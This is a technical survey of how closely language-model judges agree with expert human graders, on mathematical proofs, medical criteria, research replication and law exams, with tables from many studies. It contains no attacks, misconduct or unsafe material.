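Judges can also trust a reference too little. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges only whether a response agreed with the reference. For example, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper was replaced with the name of someone who had never played football. Half the responses matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

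On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random replacements. It often rejected responses that matched the new reference. The drop disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already treated as correct, so the judges could compare a response with a reference, but their own knowledge overrode the comparison. Detailed instructions, solved examples and a request to reason step by step did not fix the problem. Models trained to reason lost much less accuracy. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its thinking version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%.

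Judges followed wrong references in one experiment and ignored them in the other, probably because of how much relevant knowledge they had. Lee and colleagues used random, often absurd replacements for facts that most models can recall easily, and plausible replacements did less damage. Krumdick and colleagues hid small errors in long solutions to difficult problems. A judge is most likely to follow a bad reference when it can't detect the error, which is also when a correct reference would help most.

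A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference, such as when the reference contains a mistake. But if the facts have changed since the judge was trained, the judge may mark up-to-date answers wrong by overruling the reference.

### Rubrics and self-written principles

A rubric lists what the judge should check but doesn't give the right answer, so developers often supply both for open-ended work. GPBam gives its judges a reference solution and has them compare it with the essay section by section for legal reasoning, completeness and citations. An essay that departs from the solution earns credit only if the departure is legally sound. To test the scale, the benchmark also has the judges grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If the solution to the other case scored well, the judges would be rewarding legal style instead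 of a correct answer.

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, writes its own criteria, called principles, for each request. It then critiques the responses by those principles and scores each one. Its developers first trained it by rejective fine-tuning, a form of rejection-sampling SFT that also discards examples the judge always gets right, because these are too easy to teach it much. They then used reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding the judge for giving the best response the highest score. The principles are not rewarded directly, so training favors them only if they lead to correct verdicts.

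At inference time, DeepSeek-GRM writes up to 32 judgments, each with its own principles, and adds up the scores. A second model, trained to predict whether a judgment is correct, selects which judgments to count. This could improve on a majority vote, because a few sound judgments can outweigh many bad ones if the second model identifies them.

Whitehouse and colleagues list the results on PPE Correctness.

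| Part of PPE Correctness | One judgment | 32 judgments with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| Mathematics | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Programming | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Following instructions | 59.8% | 70.4% |
| Average | 59.8% | 63.2% |

Most of the gain came from instruction-following tasks, which often consist of explicit requirements that a judge can turn into a checklist. In programming, the judge stayed close to chance. Knowing that a program should handle unusual inputs doesn't tell the judge whether it does. The table doesn't separate the effect of extra votes from that of the second model, and it has no version of the judge without principles.

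A J1 experiment comes closer to testing self-written criteria. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B version to plan its evaluation first, and it scored 58.9% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.2% for the usual version. The planning version scored about 2 points higher on FollowBenchEval, the test of detailed instructions, and 1.6 points lower on RM-Bench. These differences are small enough to be chance. However, the usual version also learned to write out criteria without the planning prompt, so the experiment shows only that an explicit instruction to do so added little.

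### Code

Some checks are easier for a program than for a language model. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter that must be entirely in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B counted by writing out its reasoning and found 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second. Despite this count, it chose the second for having more. The paper's judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second response was not all in capitals, so it chose the first.

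TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning and code. It writes some Python, a separate program runs the code and returns the output, and the judge continues until it reaches a verdict. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference examples, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reward is

$$R = R_c\,(0.1 + 0.9\,k)$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The value of $k$ is 1 if the output has the right format and the judge ran code at most three times without errors, and 0 if not. A correct verdict with faulty code therefore earns only 0.1. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge earns the full reward only if it runs no code at all, which teaches it when code is unnecessary.

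The team trained two versions of the judge. Before reinforcement learning, TIR-Judge-Distill went through SFT on about 10,000 correct judgments by Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model that also ran code. TIR-Judge-Zero, which had no teacher, started with reinforcement learning and then wrote four judgments of each example. The team kept one with a correct verdict and working code, preferring judgments that were short or ran code only a few times. They fine-tuned the original model on the judgments they kept, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

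The table gives accuracy for the 8B judges on pairs of responses. The first five rows are the parts of PPE Correctness.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge-Distill | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
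| Programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench (programming) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

(The JudgeBench scores appear to be ordinary accuracy, so they are not comparable with J4R's 64.9%.)

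Access to code without training helped in mathematics but lowered the score on IFBench by almost 9 points. After training, the largest gains were in following instructions, mathematics and programming, where a program can count words, redo a calculation or run a solution. On general knowledge and graduate-level science, where code can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't know, TIR-Judge-Zero gained at most 3 points and TIR-Judge-Distill's scores fell.

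The judge learned about as well from its own judgments as from those of a stronger model. At 8B, the two versions have almost the same average over six pairwise benchmarks, and at 4B, TIR-Judge-Zero, which had no teacher, leads by just over a point. The teacher's examples helped on IFBench at both sizes, while TIR-Judge-Zero did better on PPE Correctness overall. Both versions used SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not test one method against the other.

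Xu, Chen and colleagues found modest gains when they used rejection-sampling SFT alone. They also trained a judge by reinforcement learning on the same data with code switched off. It did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety, so TIR-Judge's gains in reasoning came partly from code.

The team attributes the improvement partly to better code, since syntax errors fell from 4.95% for the untrained 8B model to 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero. But the untrained model made too few syntax errors to explain a 10-point gain on PPE Correctness. More likely, training mainly taught the judge what to check and how to use the result.

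If a problem and its solution can be written in a formal language, a proof checker can replace the judge. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. For example, a formal proof that 2 is the only real root of $4x^3 - 9x - 14$ must also rule out every other real number, and the checker rejects the proof if that part is missing. A person or another program still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

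## Agreement with human graders on mathematical proofs

Proof checkers accept only formal proofs, but most proofs are written in ordinary language. An expert has to read every step of these, because the final answer does not determine the grade. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives the example of finding every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 tried $g(x) = ax + b$, found $g(x) = 5x$, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but the proof would earn little or nothing in a competition because o3 ruled out only other functions of the form $ax + b$.

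Models often reach the correct answer without a valid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) scored models on competition problems with known answers, first by the answer alone and then by whether the proof was also valid. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8%, but it lowered o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

### How far human graders agree

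For *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) collected 65 answers to first-year problems at Imperial College London. Three experienced students wrote the answers, some with deliberate mistakes, and two experts graded each one from 0 to 5. The experts gave the same grade to 32.3% of the answers and were within one point of each other on 72.3%, and their grades had a correlation of only 0.49. The marking scheme described each grade in general terms, such as "minor mistakes", so the experts had to decide how serious each mistake was.

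Gohr and colleagues also built a system in which one model writes feedback on an answer and another turns the feedback into a grade. The grades from its most reliable version had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts' reconciled grades. This is not directly comparable to the correlation of 0.49 between the experts, because the reconciled grades contain fewer random errors than one expert's. If two graders are equally reliable and err independently, the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with the true grade. Each expert's correlation with the true grade would then be $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$, which is higher than the system's correlation with the reconciled grades.

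Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found that human graders in a proof-based computer science course agreed with each other much more often than with a language model. They had a graduate assistant and an undergraduate assistant grade each of 30 students' answers to a five-part problem, using the course's rubric. The two groups of assistants agreed on 86.7% of the grades for solution quality, while the graduate assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed on only 67.3%.

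Agreement is higher when graders only have to call a proof correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 graders who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the 5,062 proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each person errs independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$, which gives an error rate of 5%. The true rate could be higher, because two people can overlook the same subtle gap. About 43% of all the proofs are correct. If the same holds for the double-graded ones, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa about 0.80.

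Kappa was lower on the harder proofs in *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026). Three experienced university teachers graded models' proofs for 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory. Kappa between pairs of teachers averaged 0.68 when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.61 when it also told the models to reason step by step.

For scales with many grades, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa:

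$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that one grader scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76. Their grades were identical 58% of the time and within one point of each other 85% of the time.

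### Verdicts of right or wrong

To test LLM judges, Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 proofs from their corpus. Of these 292 proofs, 36% are correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would be right 64% of the time. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label when the judge had no reference solution.

| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
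| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B (trained on the corpus) | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B (the same model before training) | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The reasoning models did well, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse than a judge that rejects every proof. The standard error is about 2 points, so the order of judges with similar scores is uncertain.

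Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best judges have reached human level. The human figure of 90.4% comes from other proofs in the corpus, but the claim seems fair for proofs of this kind. If the human labels are wrong 5% of the time, and a judge matches them 90.8% of the time with errors independent of theirs, then it is also wrong about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives OPC-R1-8B an error rate of about 8%.

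OPC-R1-8B, the study's trained judge, started as a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text. GRPO training then rewarded it for verdicts that matched the human labels. This raised its accuracy by 13 points with a single verdict and by 17 points with a vote over five verdicts. Voting added less than a point before training and more than 4 points afterwards, so the training seems to have removed many mistakes that the model made every time.

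The training and test proofs come from the same competitions and the same proof-writing models, which probably inflates the result. The gain was smaller on other data, but it did not disappear. The team did not train a judge by SFT on the same labels, so the experiment shows the combined value of human labels and reinforcement learning, but not how much SFT could have achieved.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models as proof graders, and all but Qwen3-235B were less accurate on their own proofs than on those of the other three. The accuracy of o3 on its own proofs was 76.9%. A model that misses a gap while writing a proof may well miss it again while grading.

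Comparing proofs with each other selected correct ones more often than grading them one at a time. On a set of hard problems, 26% of o4-mini's proofs were correct. Choosing one of eight attempts using o4-mini's own verdicts or scores raised this to 36%, and choosing one using a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%.

### Good averages from poor grades

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt. It receives the problem, the solution to grade, a reference solution and guidelines for that problem. It awards 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 otherwise. Human experts could give any grade from 0 to 7.

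The team compared ProofAutoGrader's grades with the experts' on 840 solutions from 14 models, which each answered 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was lower, at 0.87, perhaps because those systems were more alike.

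These correlations compare one average per model, so errors on individual proofs can cancel. The table shows an imaginary judge that grades three models on four problems each.

| Model | Human grades | Judge's grades | Average from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| B | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 7, 0 | 3.50 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 0, 7 | 5.25 |

The averages match exactly, so their correlation is 1 and the judge ranks the models perfectly. Yet it is wrong about 6 of the 12 proofs, and its kappa is 0, which means its agreement with the human graders on individual proofs is no better than chance.

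This can happen even if the errors only partly cancel. Suppose a judge's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on a seven-point scale. The error in an average over 30 problems then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.37 points. The 14 models' human averages on the basic problems range from 12% to 89% of full marks, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Because this spread is much larger than the error, the judge's averages would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the human ones.

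ProofAutoGrader's errors are milder than the imaginary judge's. Luong and colleagues sorted all 840 solutions into a confusion matrix, which counts how often each human grade coincides with each automatic grade. The most common confusion was between incorrect proofs and proofs with partial progress. Since these categories are worth 0 and 1 point, one such mistake changes a model's average over 30 problems by a thirtieth of a point. Such a mistake barely affects a ranking of models, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a failed proof contains a useful idea.

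The team also built IMO-GradingBench to test individual grades. Its 1,000 solutions are divided about equally among the four categories, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, o3, put 54.0% in the right category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 44.3%. These judges saw no reference solution or guidelines, which is another reason the test was harder than ProofAutoGrader's task.

### Partial credit and reference solutions

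*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reference material helps with individual grades. The grader was also a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was tested on two sets of solutions. The first came from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades for models' answers to olympiad problems. Most of those grades were zero, so the team left out many of the solutions that scored zero. The second set was Gemini's own answers to 90 problems from IMO shortlists, which the team graded on a four-level scale.

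When given only the problem and the solution, the grader recognized complete proofs well but gave weak ones too much credit. On the MathArena set, it rarely gave fewer than 3 points out of 7 to a solution with partial progress. Its grade was within one point of the human grade 32% of the time, compared with 56% if every solution had simply been given the most common grade.

In the full RefGrader method, the model groups several known solutions by approach, picks the group most similar to the solution being graded, and breaks that group's approach into its main ideas. It then divides 7 points among those ideas to make a rubric and grades the solution with it. The table gives the weighted kappa between the model's grades and human grades, and the average error in points.

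| Material for the grader | MathArena: kappa | Error | IMO shortlist: kappa | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| Plus a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| Plus a rubric made from it | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Rubric with more points for ideas that are hard to find | 0.72 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 |

The rubric helped considerably more than the reference solution alone. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, because averaging several grades from the simple prompt did not consistently help.

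In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, reference solutions changed judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and the weak R1-Qwen3-8B gained the most. The two results are compatible because a judge can reject a proof after finding one serious error, but to give partial credit it must know how far the attempt got along a route to the solution. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a judge able to solve a problem one way may still be unable to measure progress along a different route.

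Ospanov and colleagues tested judges with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should each lose certain marks. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. With the extra material, every model's weighted kappa was below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between the experts. Without it, the best model reached 0.53. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it, apparently because they could not follow the reference.

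The judges included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are newer than the judges in the 2025 studies but older than the strongest models of late 2026. The altered solutions stay close to the official ones, so the test provides little evidence of how judges grade solutions that take an original approach.

A different way of asking helped some of these models without any training. In Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, the model writes a case for each of the eight possible grades. It then repeatedly picks one of the cases and rates how fair it is. At round $t$ it picks the grade $g$ with the highest value of

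$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is that grade's average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the model has rated it, and $c$ sets how much to favor grades with few ratings. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary grades, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing (0.64 to 0.66). With only 48 solutions these figures are rough, but at least for the first two models, part of the shortfall seems to lie in how they choose a grade.

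### Lenient and harsh judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges' leniency. It uses 272 proof problems from ten fields, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models answered the problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The team then prompted seven models to grade the same proofs, and counted a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass.

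The table shows three of the judges. The accuracies, and the shares of good proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama marked as failing, are calculated from the other figures and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

| Judge | Pass rate | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

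Gonzalez and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 the best aligned in strictness because its pass rate is closest to the experts'. But that is partly because its errors cancel, as with the imaginary judge above. It wrongly passes about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly fails about 8%. GPT-5.2 Pro judges individual proofs better, even though its pass rate is further from the experts'. Llama 4 Maverick is only 6 points more accurate than a judge that passes everything.

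Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts failed. The weaker judges may have been lenient partly because of how the proofs looked. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

The direction of error also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, perhaps because the models deducted points for omitting standard steps that the experts accepted without seeing them written out. A single correction for a judge's average leniency would therefore not work across fields.

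Changing the rubric had little effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with theirs under a rubric based on correctness by an expert's standards, and 0.67 under one that penalized advanced theorems from outside the course. Gonzalez and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's own standards override instructions. The correlations can't establish that, because the experts graded only with the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second perfectly would have agreed with them less. The judges' average scores did fall under the stricter rubric, but only slightly.

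In GTBench, GPT-4o judged proofs with a reference solution, and it was more lenient than the teachers with some models and stricter with others. Its kappa with the teachers averaged 0.50 on proofs written without the instruction to reason step by step. It passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs, close to the teachers' 81%, but 27% of Mistral Large 3's, compared with the teachers' 12%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reasoned step by step, its proofs averaged more than 7,600 words. GPT-4o rejected all of them, while the teachers accepted 18%. These differences are only suggestive because, with 11 problems, a single proof changes the pass rate by about 9 percentage points.

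On students' work, o3-mini was too harsh. Mahinpei and colleagues had two copies of the model grade each answer and a third choose between their grades, with the instructor's solution and the rubric in the prompt. The model often found a real mistake but penalized it more than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for approaches that differed from the instructor's. A reference solution can therefore make grading worse if the judge treats it as the only acceptable approach. On the last part of the problem, the two groups of assistants agreed on 93% of the grades, while the graduate assistants and the model agreed on 33%.

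Gohr and colleagues tested this weakness with a correct proof that a model would not expect. The problem is to show that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so at least one of these two groups is infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each prime in the second, gives a multiple of 6, so whichever group is infinite gives infinitely many such multiples.

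GPT-4.1 told the student that this proof had serious gaps. It suggested writing the multiples as $3 + (6n - 3)$ and relying on there being infinitely many primes of the form $6n - 3$. But all numbers of that form are divisible by 3, so the only prime among them is 3. The reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5 accepted the proof, although o4-mini had expected a different proof using a much deeper theorem. GPT-4.1 failed on all five such unusual cases, while o4-mini and GPT-5 each did well on two.

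ProofAutoGrader made mistakes in both directions, grading some proofs too leniently and others too harshly. It missed an error in a proof that concluded $B \ge C$ from $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$. In another case, a model found a new approach to a geometry problem but left an easily supplied condition out of a lemma. The human grader gave the proof 6 points out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader treated the whole solution as wrong. Luong and colleagues say it scores too high overall.

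In Ospanov and colleagues' results, whether a model grades above or below humans depends on the model. With the same prompt, reference solution and marking scheme, and a majority vote over 16 grades, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 2.15 points above the human grades, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 above and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38 above, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.62 below.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic grades

Nearly all the judges in these studies were general-purpose models with a prompt, including ProofAutoGrader, RefGrader and all the judges in QEDBench, GTBench and the two studies of undergraduate work. Apart from OPC-R1-8B, the only trained language-model graders were two by Ospanov and colleagues. (DeepSeek also trained a proof verifier by reinforcement learning, mainly to help train its DeepSeekMath-V2 model.)

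Ospanov and colleagues trained graders with SFT on synthetic examples. To make each example, Claude Opus 4.6 took a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target grade, and inserted errors to match the grade. It then criticized and revised its work until the errors seemed to fit the grade. On a sample of 50 examples, the target grades had a weighted kappa of 0.78 with experts' grades. The table shows the effect of SFT on two models with their thinking mode off. Bias is the average amount by which a model's grade exceeds the correct one.

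| Model | With reference and scheme: kappa | Bias | Without them: kappa | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | +3.23 → +0.27 | 0.06 → 0.07 | +0.63 → +0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | +1.54 → +0.77 | −0.11 → 0.06 | −3.40 → +0.21 |

SFT helped both models when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, agreement stayed close to chance, even though the bias nearly vanished in the larger model. That model seems to have learned what grades are typical without learning to find the errors that determine them.

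This result fits the view that SFT falls short when a judge must do the reasoning itself, but it is weak evidence. With thinking off, the models had less room to work through a proof. Ospanov and colleagues describe the gains as closer agreement with human graders, but their table's caption refers to synthetic samples. They did not train the same models by reinforcement learning for comparison. OPC-R1-8B improved without a reference solution, but it reasoned before giving its verdict, was trained on human labels and only had to call each proof correct or incorrect. The Open Proof Corpus would allow a fairer test, because it is public and large enough to train one model both ways on the same human verdicts.

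## Agreement with experts outside mathematics and with public preferences

One of the largest tests of an LLM judge against experts comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a model's answer and marked whether it met a given criterion, such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, usually with two physicians judging each combination.

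Prompted GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.435.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and both figures ranged from 55% to 75%. But the average physician is a modest standard here, because physicians split on 22.5% of the combinations, which would be a kappa of about 0.36 if each combination had exactly two graders. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the splits, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most splits concern borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split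 but explained only about 3% of the variation.

Average agreement can also hide weaknesses on particular criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with physicians more often on negative criteria (0.920) than on positive ones (0.768), as measured by AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians, where even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

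### Attempts to replicate research

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used rubric items to grade a much longer task. A model reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results, which would take an expert at least several days. With help from each paper's authors, the team divided a successful replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 such requirements in total. Each one passes or fails, and the final score is a weighted average.

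To test LLM judges, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand. Each judge was a prompted model that received the paper, the rubric, one requirement and the ten files it had ranked most relevant.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

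The three reasoning models did best, as they did on JudgeBench. Starace and colleagues call o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, but say it is less accurate than an expert.

Its remaining errors could greatly inflate the scores of weak submissions. If a submission meets 10% of its requirements and the judge is wrong about 17% of items in each direction, the submission will score about 24%. The real errors can't be spread this evenly, because the same judge gave one model's attempts an average score of only 2.6%. The judge's accuracy on these five replications may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the attempts that models produce.

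PaperBench is also the closest of these studies to software review, because many of its requirements concern whether code implements a method correctly. *BigCodeArena* (2025) measured human agreement on software by having two experienced programmers run the code from 470 comparisons and choose the better result. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67), and with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Many disagreements involved two working programs that handled inputs or errors differently.

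### Comparisons of whole answers

Early evidence that language-model judges fall short of experts came from comparisons of whole answers. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), by Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, compared GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who chose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

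Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 points in each field, which is one question out of 25. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. The experts agreed with it less, and the written explanations suggest why. One psychologist rejected an answer as harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and tended to favor the more detailed answer.

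Much newer models still differ from specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and prompted models compared AI tools' answers to clinicians' questions. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The tau between each model's ranking of the tools and the specialists' was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Combining the models' judgments gave −0.067. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, and tools of similar quality can easily swap places in a ranking.

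*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work from 44 occupations, including software development. For each of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation chose between a model's work and a human professional's. The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the team's grader, trained from GPT-5, agreed with them 65.7% of the time. A tie counts as half agreement with either choice, so a grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

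### What small rubric items add and leave out

Dividing a judgment into small items can raise agreement because graders no longer have to weigh one quality against another. Suppose two physicians agree that one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. If one physician cares more about accuracy and the other about clarity, they will agree on every item but disagree about which answer is better. Items also supply expert knowledge, so a judge that would otherwise overlook a drug interaction can still check whether an answer mentions it.

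Grading small items does not guarantee high agreement. Szymanski's dietitians agreed 75% of the time on whole answers, which gives a kappa of 0.50 if each answer was equally likely to win. The HealthBench physicians' kappa was lower, at about 0.36. HealthBench's 34 criteria apply to many different conversations, which leaves more to the physician's interpretation. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that criteria written for the particular task do the most to increase judges' agreement with people.

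In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 27 prompted models on German law exams. Giving GPT-5 a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its weighted kappa with the human grades from 0.58 to 0.91 on 16 public-law scripts, and from 0.31 to 0.60 on 71 criminal-law scripts. The weighted kappa between the instructor and the assistants who used the scheme was also 0.91 in public law. But GPT-5's 0.91 is the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, on only 16 answers to one case. According to Nagl, the same materials lowered agreement for GPT-5.1.

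Most of a rubric's benefit may come from knowing the criteria rather than from grading them one at a time. Nagl describes a study of 205 scripts from four American law exams, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Asking GPT-5 to score each part of the rubric separately did not improve the agreement further.

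Part of the agreement also comes from grading that discards information. Two graders who only have to decide whether an answer mentions a rule will agree more often than two who must also decide how well it applies the rule. An answer can meet most of the criteria and still contain an error that should fail it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared an LLM judge with the committee for a Polish exam that qualifies people to decide public-procurement appeals. According to Nagl, the judge had the committee's grading criteria and a correct analysis of the case, yet it gave three model-written judgments scores of 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

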